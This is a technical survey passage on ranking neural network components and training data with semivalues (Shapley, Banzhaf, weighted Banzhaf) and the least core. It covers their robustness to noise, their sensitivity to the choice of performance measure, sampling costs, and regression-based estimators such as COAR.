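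| Dataset | Features | Banzhaf | Best Beta Shapley | Egalitarian least core | Largest error | Fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture phases | 32 | 10.32 | 10.28 | 10.19 | 10.37 | 10.77 |
| Theorem proving | 51 | 31.52 | 30.56 | 30.08 | 31.97 | 33.50 |
| Wave energy | 48 | 17.77 | 17.65 | 17.16 | 16.90 | 18.09 |
| Jannis | 54 | 24.53 | 24.21 | 25.19 | 25.23 | 27.27 |
| Spambase | 57 | 26.67 | 26.83 | 26.14 | 26.07 | 26.74 |
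| Superconduct | 81 | 31.58 | 31.64 | 31.95 | 30.35 | 31.67 |
| Letter | 16 | 1.85 | 1.44 | 2.14 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Pendigits | 16 | 4.78 | 4.52 | 4.82 | 4.71 | 4.84 |
| EEG eye state | 14 | 4.35 | 4.44 | 4.06 | 4.18 | 4.40 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 2.84 | 2.68 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.89 |
| Elevators | 18 | 8.01 | 8.12 | 8.15 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Credit | 10 | 3.37 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 3.07 | 3.29 |

The Banzhaf value beat the best Beta Shapley setting on eight of the 12 datasets, so it also beat the Shapley value on at least those eight. On five datasets, the gap between the Banzhaf and Beta Shapley results was less than 1 per cent. The egalitarian least core beat the Banzhaf value on only five datasets, and no method was best on all 12.

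Efficiency made no consistent difference. The largest-error fit, which resembles the least core but has no efficiency constraint, did better than the least core on five datasets, worse on six and equally well on one. The strongest evidence against linearity is that the fifth-power fit beat the Banzhaf value on 11 datasets. Li and colleagues tried several exponents, so singling out this one after seeing the results somewhat overstates its advantage. However, for the six datasets with more than 30 features, they computed the semivalues exactly but estimated the nonlinear scores from 1,000 coalitions per feature, which favoured the semivalues.

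The *TreeGrad-Ranker* experiments also favour a nonlinear method, again with input features as the players. It starts from the Banzhaf value and repeatedly adjusts each feature's inclusion probability to improve the objective directly. On decision trees, it did significantly better than the semivalues when features were added from the top of the ranking, and about as well when features were added from the bottom. The best Beta Shapley setting often differed between the two orders.

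These results may not carry over to neural network components. When features are missing, a decision tree can average its predictions over their possible values, so small coalitions still give sensible outputs. A network with most of its filters off may perform at chance, and then much of the inclusion AUC would be the same for every ranking. Li and colleagues define weighted versions of their nonlinear fits, which could concentrate on coalitions with most components on. They did not include these versions in their experiments.

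## Which rankings survive noisy measurements

If a coalition's score changes from one measurement to the next, the ranking can change too, even when a researcher measures all 2ⁿ coalitions. Measuring only a sample of them adds a separate error.

Wang and Jia drew attention to measurement noise in 2022, in their work on training data. They scored each coalition, a subset of the training examples, by the accuracy of a neural network trained on it. This accuracy varies between runs because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. They scored CIFAR-10 photographs in five runs that differed only in the random seed, and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

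| Score | Average correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

With leave-one-out scores or Shapley values, fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked photographs stayed at the top in all five runs. Wang and Jia also reduced the noise in stages by training several times on each subset and averaging the results. The Banzhaf ranking was the most stable, and the difference in stability between it and the other rankings was larger when there was more noise.

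### The safety margin

Wang and Jia explain this result with a worst-case theorem. For two components i and j, let g_s be the average of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over all coalitions S of s other components. They call the pair τ-distinguishable if g_s is at least τ for every s from 0 to n − 2, where τ is a positive number. In other words, i has to beat j by at least τ on average at every coalition size.

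The safety margin of a semivalue is the size of the smallest error that could reverse the order of a τ-distinguishable pair. The size of an error is the square root of the sum of its squares over all 2ⁿ coalition scores. Wang and Jia give these margins:

- Leave-one-out: τ
- Shapley: τ(n − 1)/√[Σ_s 1/C(n−2, s)]
- Banzhaf: τ2^(n/2 − 1)

They prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. The proof starts from the difference between two scores,

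φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ_S r(|S|) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})], where r(s) = q(s) + q(s + 1).

Here S runs over the coalitions that contain neither i nor j. The weights r(|S|) add up to 1, so the difference is a weighted average of the g_s, and for a τ-distinguishable pair it is at least τ. An error does the most damage when it is concentrated on the coalitions with the largest weights. The smallest error that can cancel a difference of τ has size

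τ/√[2 Σ_S r(|S|)²].

This is largest when the weights, which add up to 1, have the smallest sum of squares. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that happens when all the weights are equal, as they are in the Banzhaf value.

The 2 under the square root appears because each S gives two coalition scores, one with i and one with j. Wang and Jia omit it, so their margins are too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out scores, a gap of τ closes if one measurement rises by τ/2 and the other falls by the same amount. This error has size τ/√2, but their formula gives τ. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the theorem still holds.

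Wang and Jia note that other weights can tie with the Banzhaf value for a fixed n, because only the sums q(s) + q(s + 1) matter. These weights alternate between odd and even coalition sizes, and Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them. Their definition of a semivalue omits the consistency axiom, which would exclude such weights. Under this axiom, q(s) + q(s + 1) is the semivalue's weight in a network with one fewer component. If those weights are all equal and n is at least 4, the inclusion probability t has mean 1/2 and variance zero, which gives the Banzhaf value.

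They chose a worst-case definition because the actual noise is hard to describe. Even for a regression with one coefficient, trained by gradient descent from a random start, they found that the error distribution has no tractable formula. They acknowledge that guarding against every possible error may be too strict when the source of the noise is known.

### Independent noise with 12 components

The calculation is simple if every coalition score has an independent error with variance σ². The variance of the difference between two scores is then

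2σ² Σ_S r(|S|)².

This is the same sum of squares as in the safety margin. With 12 components, S runs over the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions of the other ten.

- Leave-one-out: one coalition has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so the variance is 2σ².
- Shapley: r(s) = 1/[11 C(10, s)], so the variance is (2σ²/121) Σ_s 1/C(10, s) = (2σ²/121) × 2.275 ≈ 0.038σ².
- Banzhaf: every weight is 1/1,024, so the variance is 2σ²/1,024 ≈ 0.002σ².
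- Weighted Banzhaf: the variance is 2σ²[p² + (1 − p)²]¹⁰, which is about 0.275σ² when p = 0.9.

Four coalition scores account for 88 per cent of the Shapley variance: i alone, j alone, the network without i and the network without j. A researcher can therefore reduce the variance by measuring these coalitions more often than the rest. There are only 24 such coalitions across all 12 components. Measuring each 100 times adds 2,376 measurements to the original 4,096 and cuts the Shapley variance to about 0.005σ².

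### When the gap shrinks as well

A small variance is useful only if the gap between the two scores stays large in comparison. The safety margin theorem ensures this by assuming that i beats j by at least τ at every coalition size. That assumption can fail in a fragile network such as Inception-v3, where two filters may differ only in large coalitions, so that the gap between their Banzhaf values shrinks along with the noise.

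The table compares two cases with 12 components and normally distributed noise. In one, i beats j by σ at every coalition size. In the other, i beats j by σ only when at least nine of the other ten components are on, and i and j are equal otherwise.

| Score | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the right order, gap at every size | Chance of the right order, gap only in large coalitions |
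|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.044σ | Over 99.9% | 60% |
| Shapley | 0.194σ | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.9 | 0.524σ | 97% | 92% |
| Leave-one-out | 1.414σ | 76% | 76% |

When the gap exists only in large coalitions, the difference between the Banzhaf values falls to about 0.011σ, a quarter of its standard deviation, and the order is little better than chance. The weighted Banzhaf value does best because it averages over several coalitions in which the components differ.

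A ranking can also be stable but misleading. In the four-head example, suppose each coalition score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leave-one-out scores rank D above A in 98 per cent of repeated experiments, and Banzhaf values do so in 76 per cent. Shapley values rank A above D in 67 per cent. Leave-one-out scores give the most repeatable ranking here, but they don't capture the joint contribution of A, B and C. The safety margin theorem doesn't apply to this pair, because A contributes more than D when B and C are both off, but less otherwise.

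Wang and Jia's tests on mislabelled training data also show that stability isn't enough. Training was noisy in these tests too, and the Banzhaf value was best at finding wrong labels on six of 13 datasets. The Shapley value and Beta(4,1) were each best on three, and leave-one-out scores on one.

The theorem covers only semivalues, but the four-head example shows how noise can affect the least core, such as when one coalition score is measured 0.1 too high.

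| Change in score | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, when the error is in the score of A alone | +0.025 | +0.0125 | +0.067 |
| B, when the error is in the score of A alone | −0.008 | −0.0125 | −0.033 |
| D, when the error is in the score of A, B and C | −0.025 | −0.0125 | 0 |

The least core depends on the coalitions with the largest shortfalls, which determine ε*. The coalition containing only A is one of these, so an error in its score changes the least core more than it changes either semivalue, and B drops from above D to a tie with it. The coalition of A, B and C has no shortfall, so a small error in its score has no effect on the least core.

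### Noise that depends on the coalition

Li and Yu object that the Banzhaf value need not be the most robust choice once we know something about the noise. They model the noise with two random numbers for each component i, aᵢ for when it is off and bᵢ for when it is on. The error in v(S) is found by multiplying together bᵢ for every component in S and aᵢ for every other component. They call this Kronecker noise, after the matrix product that gives its covariances.

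The pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) are independent across components, with mean zero and the same covariances. Let V_off be the variance of aᵢ, V_on the variance of bᵢ, and K their covariance. The error in v(S) then has variance

V_on^|S| V_off^(n−|S|).

When V_on is larger than V_off, large coalitions are noisier. When it is smaller, small coalitions are noisier.

Li and Yu prove that the most robust semivalue is the weighted Banzhaf value with

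p = (V_off − K)/(V_off + V_on − 2K),

provided that K is smaller than both variances. With more than three components, no other semivalue does as well. If V_off and V_on are equal, the formula gives p = 1/2, the ordinary Banzhaf value.

We can see where the formula comes from by working out the error in one weighted Banzhaf value, which is

(bᵢ − aᵢ) × Π_{j≠i} [p bⱼ + (1 − p) aⱼ].

Each factor in the product has variance p²V_on + (1 − p)²V_off + 2p(1 − p)K. Li and Yu's value of p minimises this variance by giving less weight to the noisier state. By their theorem, it also minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix of all n scores, a measure of the total spread of the noise. The determinant doesn't account for the gaps between scores, so a small determinant doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

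Li and Yu first tested the formula on artificial noise, with ten training examples as the players. In one set of tests they set V_off to 1.5 and V_on to 0.5, which gives p = 0.75 if K is 0. The predicted weight produced rankings close to the noise-free ones, and the Banzhaf value wasn't always the most robust. They then fitted the model to real training noise on two small datasets. The predicted weights, 0.526 and 0.534, did best there too, but they are so close to 1/2 that these results give little reason to abandon p = 1/2.

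The larger experiments used 1,000 or 2,000 training examples and ten random seeds. Li and Yu tried 21 values of p and reported the value with the highest average Spearman correlation between runs. The table shows five of the 20 datasets they list.

| Dataset | Best p | Correlation at best p | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 |
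| Letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 |
| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |

The best p was below 1/2 on 16 datasets, above it on three and exactly 1/2 on one. The Banzhaf value was more consistent than the Shapley value on all 20. These figures overstate the benefit of tuning p, because Li and Yu chose the best p after seeing the results. They also estimated most of the scores from samples of coalitions, using a less efficient method for the Shapley value, so the differences include sampling error.

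The value of p that gave the most consistent ranking was often a poor choice for finding wrong labels. On the 2dplanes dataset, p = 0.8 gave the most consistent ranking, but p = 0.05 found wrong labels best, with an F1 of 0.609, compared with 0.346 for the Banzhaf value and 0.412 for the Shapley value.

### Where the noise comes from in ablation

The noise in these experiments came from retraining, which component ranking doesn't require. With zero or mean ablation, a trained network gives the same output for the same input and coalition, apart from small rounding differences, so even leave-one-out scores are repeatable on the same examples. The remaining noise comes from the choice of evaluation examples and from any random replacement values.

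Researchers usually evaluate every coalition on the same examples, so the errors are shared. Suppose there are m examples, chosen at random. By linearity, a component's semivalue is an average over these examples, so the variance of the difference between two components is

Var(d)/m,

where d is the difference between their scores on one random example. The number of coalitions doesn't appear in this formula, so the Banzhaf value loses the advantage it had with independent noise.

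Some errors shared across coalitions cancel, but others don't. If the examples are easy and raise every coalition's score by the same amount, no marginal contribution changes. But if a head helps with French whichever other heads are on, and the sample has too many French questions, every coalition containing that head scores too high by the same amount, c. Semivalues satisfy linearity and consistency, so every semivalue for that head is also too high by exactly c.

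A researcher could make the errors independent by using new examples for each coalition, but this doesn't always help. Suppose we compare the leave-one-out scores of two heads using 1,000 questions, and the two ablated networks differ in whether they answer correctly on 4 per cent of them. The standard error of the difference in scores is about 0.6 percentage points if both networks answer the same questions, but can be as high as 2.2 points if each gets its own 1,000. For Banzhaf values with 12 components, using 1,000 new questions for every coalition would reduce the standard error of the difference to at most 0.07 points, but would take about 4.1 million questions.

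Resample ablation adds noise because the replacement outputs are random. The errors are largely independent if the researcher draws new replacements for every coalition, but shared if the researcher uses the same replacements for all of them. Either way, the full network has no replacement noise, and a leave-one-out coalition has noise from only one component.

The noise is therefore likely to grow, at least initially, as more components are switched off. In Li and Yu's model, V_off is then larger than V_on, which gives a p above 1/2 and so favours large coalitions. Large coalitions also keep most of the network working. But this is a prediction, since neither Wang and Jia nor Li and Yu tested a fixed network. The noise may fall again in very small coalitions, where accuracy stays at chance whatever the replacement values are.

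A researcher who stores each coalition's score on each evaluation example can check how much the ranking depends on those examples without running new ablations. The researcher draws new samples of the examples and recalculates the ranking from the stored scores. If two heads often change places, the data don't support ranking one above the other.

### Changing the performance measure

A ranking can also change with the performance measure. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, with training examples as the players. They used 100 training examples from each dataset and varied only the performance measure, keeping the trained models and the sampled orders the same.

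They compared accuracy with F1 and with log loss, which depends on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. The table shows Kendall correlations, which run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log loss, Shapley | Accuracy and log loss, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
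| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

The Banzhaf ranking was more stable on seven of the eight datasets when the measure changed from accuracy to F1, but less stable on five of the eight when it changed from accuracy to log loss. For the change to log loss, the average correlation was close to zero for both methods.

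Tamine and colleagues explain the F1 result geometrically. Accuracy and F1 both depend on the share of test examples that the model correctly labels positive and the share that it labels positive, correctly or not. Each training example has a score for each of these two quantities, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. A performance measure that combines the quantities linearly corresponds to a direction on this plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. F1 isn't linear, so they use a linear approximation.

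If the points lie close to a single line through the origin, most changes of direction don't change their order. The Banzhaf points lay close to such a line. On the Titanic data, contributions to the two quantities were most closely aligned in medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight. On the Breast data, they were aligned at every size, so the choice of semivalue made little difference. This explanation doesn't cover log loss, because log loss depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the labels.

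They also measure how far the direction has to turn, on average, before a given number of pairs change places. The score is 1 when all the points lie on a line, and a lower score means a less stable ranking. When the threshold was 500 of the 4,950 pairs in the Titanic data, the score was 0.058 for Shapley values and 0.44 for Banzhaf values. The method requires only linearity, so researchers could apply it to network components, for example to see how a ranking changes with the balance between two tasks.

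Researchers ranking components often have to choose between accuracy and a smoother measure such as loss or a logit, and this choice can change the ranking whatever weights the semivalue uses. Suppose a network answers two questions. On the first, the right answer's logit is 1 above the wrong answer's without head E, and E raises it by 5. On the second, the right answer's logit is 0.5 below the wrong answer's without head F, and F raises it by 1. Neither head affects the other question. Every semivalue ranks E first if the measure is the right answer's logit but F first if it is accuracy, because only F changes an answer from wrong to right.

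| Head | Contribution to the average logit gap | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2.5 | 0 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each head adds the same amount to every coalition, so every semivalue gives exactly these scores. E ranks first by logit gap and F ranks first by accuracy for every value of p. An engineer who wants to preserve accuracy should rank heads by accuracy, or at least check that the smoother measure gives a similar order.

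## How many ablations each score needs

A network of 12 components has 4,096 coalitions, few enough to measure them all, but one of 30 components has more than a billion. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* that exact Shapley and Banzhaf values are #P-hard to compute in general. There is therefore probably no fast algorithm that works for every game. Researchers instead measure a random sample of coalitions, which adds sampling error to any noise in the measurements.

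### Permutation sampling

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by applying the random-order definition to a sample of m orders instead of all n! orders. They switch the components on one at a time in each order, measure the score after every step, and average each component's credits.

Suppose the first order in the four-head example is B, D, A, C. Head B gets 1.0, D gets 0.3, and A and C get 0. If the second order is D, A, C, B, then D gets 0.3 again and A gets 1.0. After two orders, the estimates are 0.5 for A and B, 0 for C and 0.3 for D. They already sum to 1.3 because the credits in each order sum to 1.3.

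D's estimate is exact after one order, since D always adds the same amount. A adds 1.0 in a third of the orders and nothing in the rest, so the standard error of its estimate after m orders is 0.47/√m. It takes 800 orders to reduce this error to half of the 0.033 gap between A and D. Measuring all 16 coalitions would be far less work here, but a large network has too many coalitions to measure, and close scores are just as hard to separate there.

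Each order takes n − 1 new measurements, because the empty and full coalitions are always the same. Suppose coalition scores lie between 0 and 1, and we want every component's error to be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees this with

m = (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

orders. The total number of measurements therefore grows slightly faster than n.

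### Using every coalition for every component

In permutation sampling, each measurement helps estimate the values of only two components, the one just switched on and the one switched on next. Wang and Jia propose an estimator for Banzhaf values that uses each measurement for all n components. The researcher tosses a fair coin for every component to decide whether it is on, measures the resulting coalition's score, and repeats this M times. A component's estimate is the mean score of the coalitions with it on, minus the mean score of those with it off.

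Suppose four draws from the four-head example give these results.

| Coalition drawn | Score |
|---|---|
| A and D | 1.3 |
| B | 1.0 |
| C and D | 1.3 |
| None | 0 |

Head A's estimate is 1.3 − 0.77 = 0.53 and D's is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, while the exact values are 0.25 and 0.3. The four measurements give every head an estimate, but a poor one, because D happened to be on only in coalitions that also had A or C. Such coincidences average out in larger samples.

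The method works because each component's coin toss is independent of the others. Both means therefore average over the same mix of other components, and the difference between them is component i's own effect. A biased coin gives the weighted Banzhaf value in the same way. Wang and Jia describe the estimator as unique to the Banzhaf value, but their proof makes an exception for weights that form a geometric series, which are the weighted Banzhaf values. A strongly biased coin requires a larger sample. At p = 0.95, a given component is off in only one coalition in twenty, so for the same spread of scores the researcher needs about five times as many coalitions as at p = 1/2.

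The same subtraction fails for the Shapley value. If we draw the coalition's size first, with every size equally likely, the coalition tends to be larger when component i is on. On average, two thirds of the other components are on when i is on, and one third when i is off. In a network of 100 heads where 99 add 0.01 each and one does nothing, the idle head would score 0.33 instead of 0.

There is a way to correct for this. Li and Yu describe an estimator called SHAP-IQ, which for Shapley values draws a size k between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/[k(n − k)], then a random coalition S of that size. The Shapley value is

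φᵢ = [v(all) − v(none)]/n + 2H × E{(Iᵢ − k/n)[v(S) − v(none)]},

where E is the average over draws, Iᵢ is 1 if i is on and 0 if it is off, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). Subtracting k/n removes the advantage of being on in large coalitions. The price is the factor 2H, which is about 15 for 1,000 components and multiplies the random variation in every measurement.

### A budget for 1,000 heads

For their Banzhaf estimator, Wang and Jia prove a bound of

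M = (32/ε²) ln(5n/δ)

coalitions. We can get a smaller number by subtracting 1/2 from every score first. For each component, we then add up the adjusted scores, with a plus sign when it is on and a minus sign when it is off, and multiply by 2/M. Hoeffding's inequality now gives M = (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ), the same expression as for permutation sampling. But here it counts single coalitions, while there it counts orders of n − 1 coalitions each.

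The table uses ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. Its times are based on three seconds per coalition, roughly the speed Dixit and colleagues achieved with Mixtral.

| Method | Score | Coalitions to measure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs of coalitions for each head | Banzhaf | 17 million | 1.6 years |
| Permutation sampling | Shapley | 8.5 million | 294 days |
| Reuse, Wang and Jia's bound | Banzhaf | 147,000 | 5 days |
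| Reuse, with SHAP-IQ's distribution of sizes | Shapley, ranking only | 119,000 | 4 days |
| Reuse, with 1/2 subtracted | Banzhaf | 8,500 | 7 hours |

In the fourth row, 1/2 replaces both k/n and v(none) in the SHAP-IQ formula. This shifts every head's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. For the first row, Wang and Jia give a bound four times smaller, but they assume marginal contributions span a range of 1, when the contributions can run from −1 to 1.

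When both scores reuse every coalition, the Shapley value needs 14 times as many ablations as the Banzhaf value. The ratio rises to a thousand if we compare the last row with permutation sampling, mostly because the estimators differ.

None of these budgets is enough to rank all 1,000 heads. The Shapley values sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.001, far less than the permitted error of 0.05. The guarantee covers the order of two heads only if their scores differ by at least 0.1. If no head has a negative Shapley value, the higher-scoring head must then score at least 0.1, and at most ten heads can. Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many measurements. Wang and Jia call their estimator close to optimal, but their lower bound for this case is nine coalitions, which barely limits how much better another estimator could be.

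The bounds also assume worst-case variation. In practice, the error of permutation sampling depends on how much a head's own contribution varies, while the error of the reuse estimator depends on how much the coalition scores vary overall. Permutation sampling therefore gives a head that has no effect a score of exactly zero, while the reuse estimator gives it a random nonzero score. For heads with small, steady effects, permutation sampling can be more accurate with the same number of measurements, even though its guarantee is much weaker.

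### Regression

Much of the error in the reuse estimator comes from the other components, as with head D in the four draws above. Fitting a linear model to all the components together removes the part of this variation that the model can explain. Fitting this model to all 2ⁿ coalitions with equal weight gives the Banzhaf values exactly, so *Kernel Banzhaf* estimates them by fitting it to a random subset of coalitions. A linear regression on random ablations therefore estimates the Banzhaf values if each component is switched off independently with probability 1/2.

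The table gives approximate standard errors for Banzhaf estimates in the four-head example, with 1,000 random measurements in total.

| Method | Head A | Head D |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs for each head | 0.039 | 0 |
| Mean with the head on minus mean with it off | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Regression | 0.016 | 0.016 |

If σ is the standard deviation of the coalition scores and R² is the share of their variation that the additive model explains, the standard error of each regression estimate is about

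2σ√(1 − R²)/√M

when M is much larger than n. In the example, R² is 53 per cent, so regression needs about half as many coalitions as a subtraction of means. In a perfectly additive network, it would recover every score exactly from n + 1 suitable coalitions. With fewer than n + 1, the regression has no unique solution, and with only slightly more, the estimates can be very unstable.

### COAR

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applied regression to network components on a large scale. Its method, COAR, works on one input at a time. It switches off a random set of components by setting their weights to zero and records the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. After many such measurements, it fits a linear model that predicts the margin from the mask, the list of components left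 on.

| Network | Components | Share switched off | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues tested the scores by predicting the margin under new masks. With 5 per cent of ResNet-50's filters off, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. Leave-one-out scores, the best of four baselines, reached 0.34. The other three baselines were neuron conductance, internal influence (a related gradient method), and a gradient-based approximation to leave-one-out scores. In ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 with 10 per cent of the filters off and fell only to 0.68 with 15 per cent off.

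COAR used more than four times as many measurements on ResNet-50 as leave-one-out scores need, but it still beat the baselines with two to five times fewer masks. The test favours COAR, whose scores come from masks like those in the test, while leave-one-out scores describe the effect of removing a single filter. Even so, the result is evidence from network components that supports choosing weights to suit the purpose.

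Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit networks. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they looked for filters that mattered more for that class than for others. Switching off eight of them cut accuracy on that class from 66 to 20 per cent while preserving overall accuracy.

COAR's target is very close to a weighted Banzhaf value with p equal to the share of components left on, but there is one difference. COAR switches off a fixed number of components each time, rather than deciding independently for each. For two components i and j, the difference between their COAR scores estimates the average of

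v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over coalitions S of exactly one size. The weighted Banzhaf value averages the same quantity over a narrow range of sizes. For ResNet-18 with p = 0.9, this range has a standard deviation of about 14 filters around an average of 2,074. The two rankings should be almost identical unless the comparison between filters changes sharply over a few dozen filters.

More seriously, keeping the same number of components on in every mask leaves the level of the scores undetermined. Adding the same amount to every score and lowering the model's constant to match doesn't change any prediction, so the measurements determine the differences between scores but not which scores are negative. A researcher who wants to remove all harmful components should instead switch each component off independently at random, which makes the target exactly the weighted Banzhaf value and also determines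 the level.

### One sample for every semivalue

A researcher who wants to compare several semivalues could run a separate set of ablations for each. Li and Yu avoid this by sorting the measurements by coalition size. For every component i and size s, their method keeps two averages: the mean score of sampled coalitions of size s with i on, and the mean with i off. A semivalue is then

φᵢ = Σ_s m_s [mean with i on at size s − mean with i off at size s − 1],

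where m_s is the total weight the semivalue puts on coalitions of s − 1 other components. Both means describe i's effect with s − 1 others on, so the problem with the idle head doesn't arise. Since no m_s is larger than 1, the formula also avoids large multipliers like the one in SHAP-IQ. Switching to another semivalue changes only the m_s.

The method measures every coalition of size 0, 1, n − 1 and n, which takes 2n + 2 measurements. It then samples coalitions of the other sizes, drawing each size s with probability proportional to 1/√[s(n − s)]. This spreads the sample over all sizes, with somewhat more at the extremes.

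Li and Yu state their guarantees for the total error, the square root of the sum of the n squared errors. By this measure, their method needs on the order of n log n measurements for the Shapley value and for Beta Shapley values with both parameters at least 1. The best earlier guarantee for the Shapley value was n(log n)². For weighted Banzhaf values, the shared sample needs on the order of n^(3/2) log n, while an estimator built for them needs n log n. A second version of the method also achieves n log n for weighted Banzhaf values by tuning the distribution of subset sizes to one chosen semivalue, but it gives up the shared sample.

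The experiments used games with 24 training examples as players and artificial games with 64 to 256 players. None used network components as players. Among the methods that can estimate every semivalue from one sample, the shared sample had the lowest error on all 18 scores tested. The tuned version had even lower error, and it beat the specialised estimators except in some of the artificial games.

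Sorting coalitions by size can leave some averages with very few samples in a large network. With 1,000 heads and 100,000 sampled coalitions, about 750 coalitions would have exactly two heads on, and a given head would be on in only one or two of those. The Shapley value gives each size a weight of only 1/1,000, so the error from any one size is small, but it can still matter because typical Shapley values are also around 1/1,000 or less.

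### The sampled least core

To estimate the least core, Li and colleagues draw distinct coalitions uniformly at random and write one linear program constraint for each. They add a tiny penalty on the sum of squares so that the solver picks the egalitarian allocation. For 1,000 heads and 147,000 coalitions, the constraints form a table of about 147 million entries, or a little over a gigabyte. Solving the program takes computing time but no further ablations, and the same measurements can also provide Banzhaf estimates.

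The number of coalitions needed is harder to determine. Yan and Procaccia's guarantee covers the share of constraints that hold but doesn't limit the error in each component's score. Leaving out constraints can only lower the smallest possible ε, so the sampled program tends to understate ε*. At the rate Li and colleagues used for their larger tabular datasets, 1,000 heads would need a million coalitions.

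Uniform sampling can fail to produce any ranking in a fragile network, because nearly every sampled coalition has about half the components on. If the network does no better in that state than with everything off, equal shares satisfy all the sampled constraints with ε = 0. Equal shares also have the smallest possible sum of squares, so the egalitarian rule selects them and every component ties. The program can rank the components only if the sample includes many coalitions with most components on.

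### Why masks drawn at one p don't suit other scores

Researchers often store their measurements, and in principle they can reweight coalitions drawn at one p to estimate a semivalue with different weights later. But the sample may not include the coalitions that the new score needs.

With 1,000 heads and p = 1/2, almost every mask has between 437 and 563 heads on. The Shapley value puts only about 13 per cent of its weight on those sizes. Reweighting can't supply the rest, and the few unusual coalitions that do turn up get enormous weights. With just 24 players, the Shapley value gives a player's contribution to the empty coalition about 350,000 times as much weight as the Banzhaf value does. (Li and Yu give 2²⁴/24, which is twice the correct figure.)

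Even a small change in p matters when there are many components. If M masks drawn at p are reweighted to estimate averages at p′, they are worth roughly

M / [1 + (p′ − p)²/(p(1 − p))]ⁿ

masks drawn at p′ directly. The table applies this to 100,000 masks of 1,000 heads drawn at p = 0.9.

| p wanted | Equivalent number of new masks |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100,000 |
| 0.91 | 33,000 |
| 0.92 | 1,200 |
| 0.95 | Fewer than one |

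A researcher who wants to know whether a ranking holds from p = 0.9 to p = 0.95 therefore needs to plan for that before running any ablations. They can draw a separate set of masks at each of several values of p, or draw a new p for each mask from the whole range and sort the results by coalition size, as Li and Yu do. The second option requires the sorting because masks with a high p tend to have more components on, so simply subtracting means would again give credit to idle heads.

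## How each score treats components that can replace one another

Two simple games show how much credit each score gives to a redundant component and to one that can't work without other components.

### Interchangeable and jointly needed components

In the first game, k components are interchangeable. The coalition score is 1 when at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise, so a component adds 1 only when the other k − 1 are all off. If each is on with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), which is the weighted Banzhaf value. The Shapley value is 1/k, the chance that a component comes first among the k in a random order.

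In the second game, all k components are necessary. Each one adds 1 only when all the others are on, so its weighted Banzhaf value is p^(k−1). Its Shapley value is the chance that it comes last in a random ordering of the components, which is again 1/k.

Each interchangeable component scores 1 alone, so the least core must give it at least 1 − ε. Adding the k constraints gives 1 ≥ k(1 − ε), so ε* is 1 − 1/k and each component gets exactly 1/k. When all k components are necessary, every smaller group scores 0, so any split into nonnegative shares satisfies the constraints with ε = 0. The egalitarian rule then gives equal shares.

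| Score of each component | k interchangeable | k jointly needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (k at least 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1/k | 1/k |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(k−1) | 1/2^(k−1) |
| Weighted Banzhaf | (1 − p)^(k−1) | p^(k−1) |
| Egalitarian least core | 1/k | 1/k |

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the egalitarian least core each give the two games the same scores. An engineer needs to distinguish the games because removing one component has no effect in the first but stops the second group from working. The games are mirror images, since the first group fails only when all its members are off and the second works only when all its members are on. Any semivalue whose distribution of t is symmetric about 1/2, including Shapley and Banzhaf, gives the same scores to a game and its mirror image.

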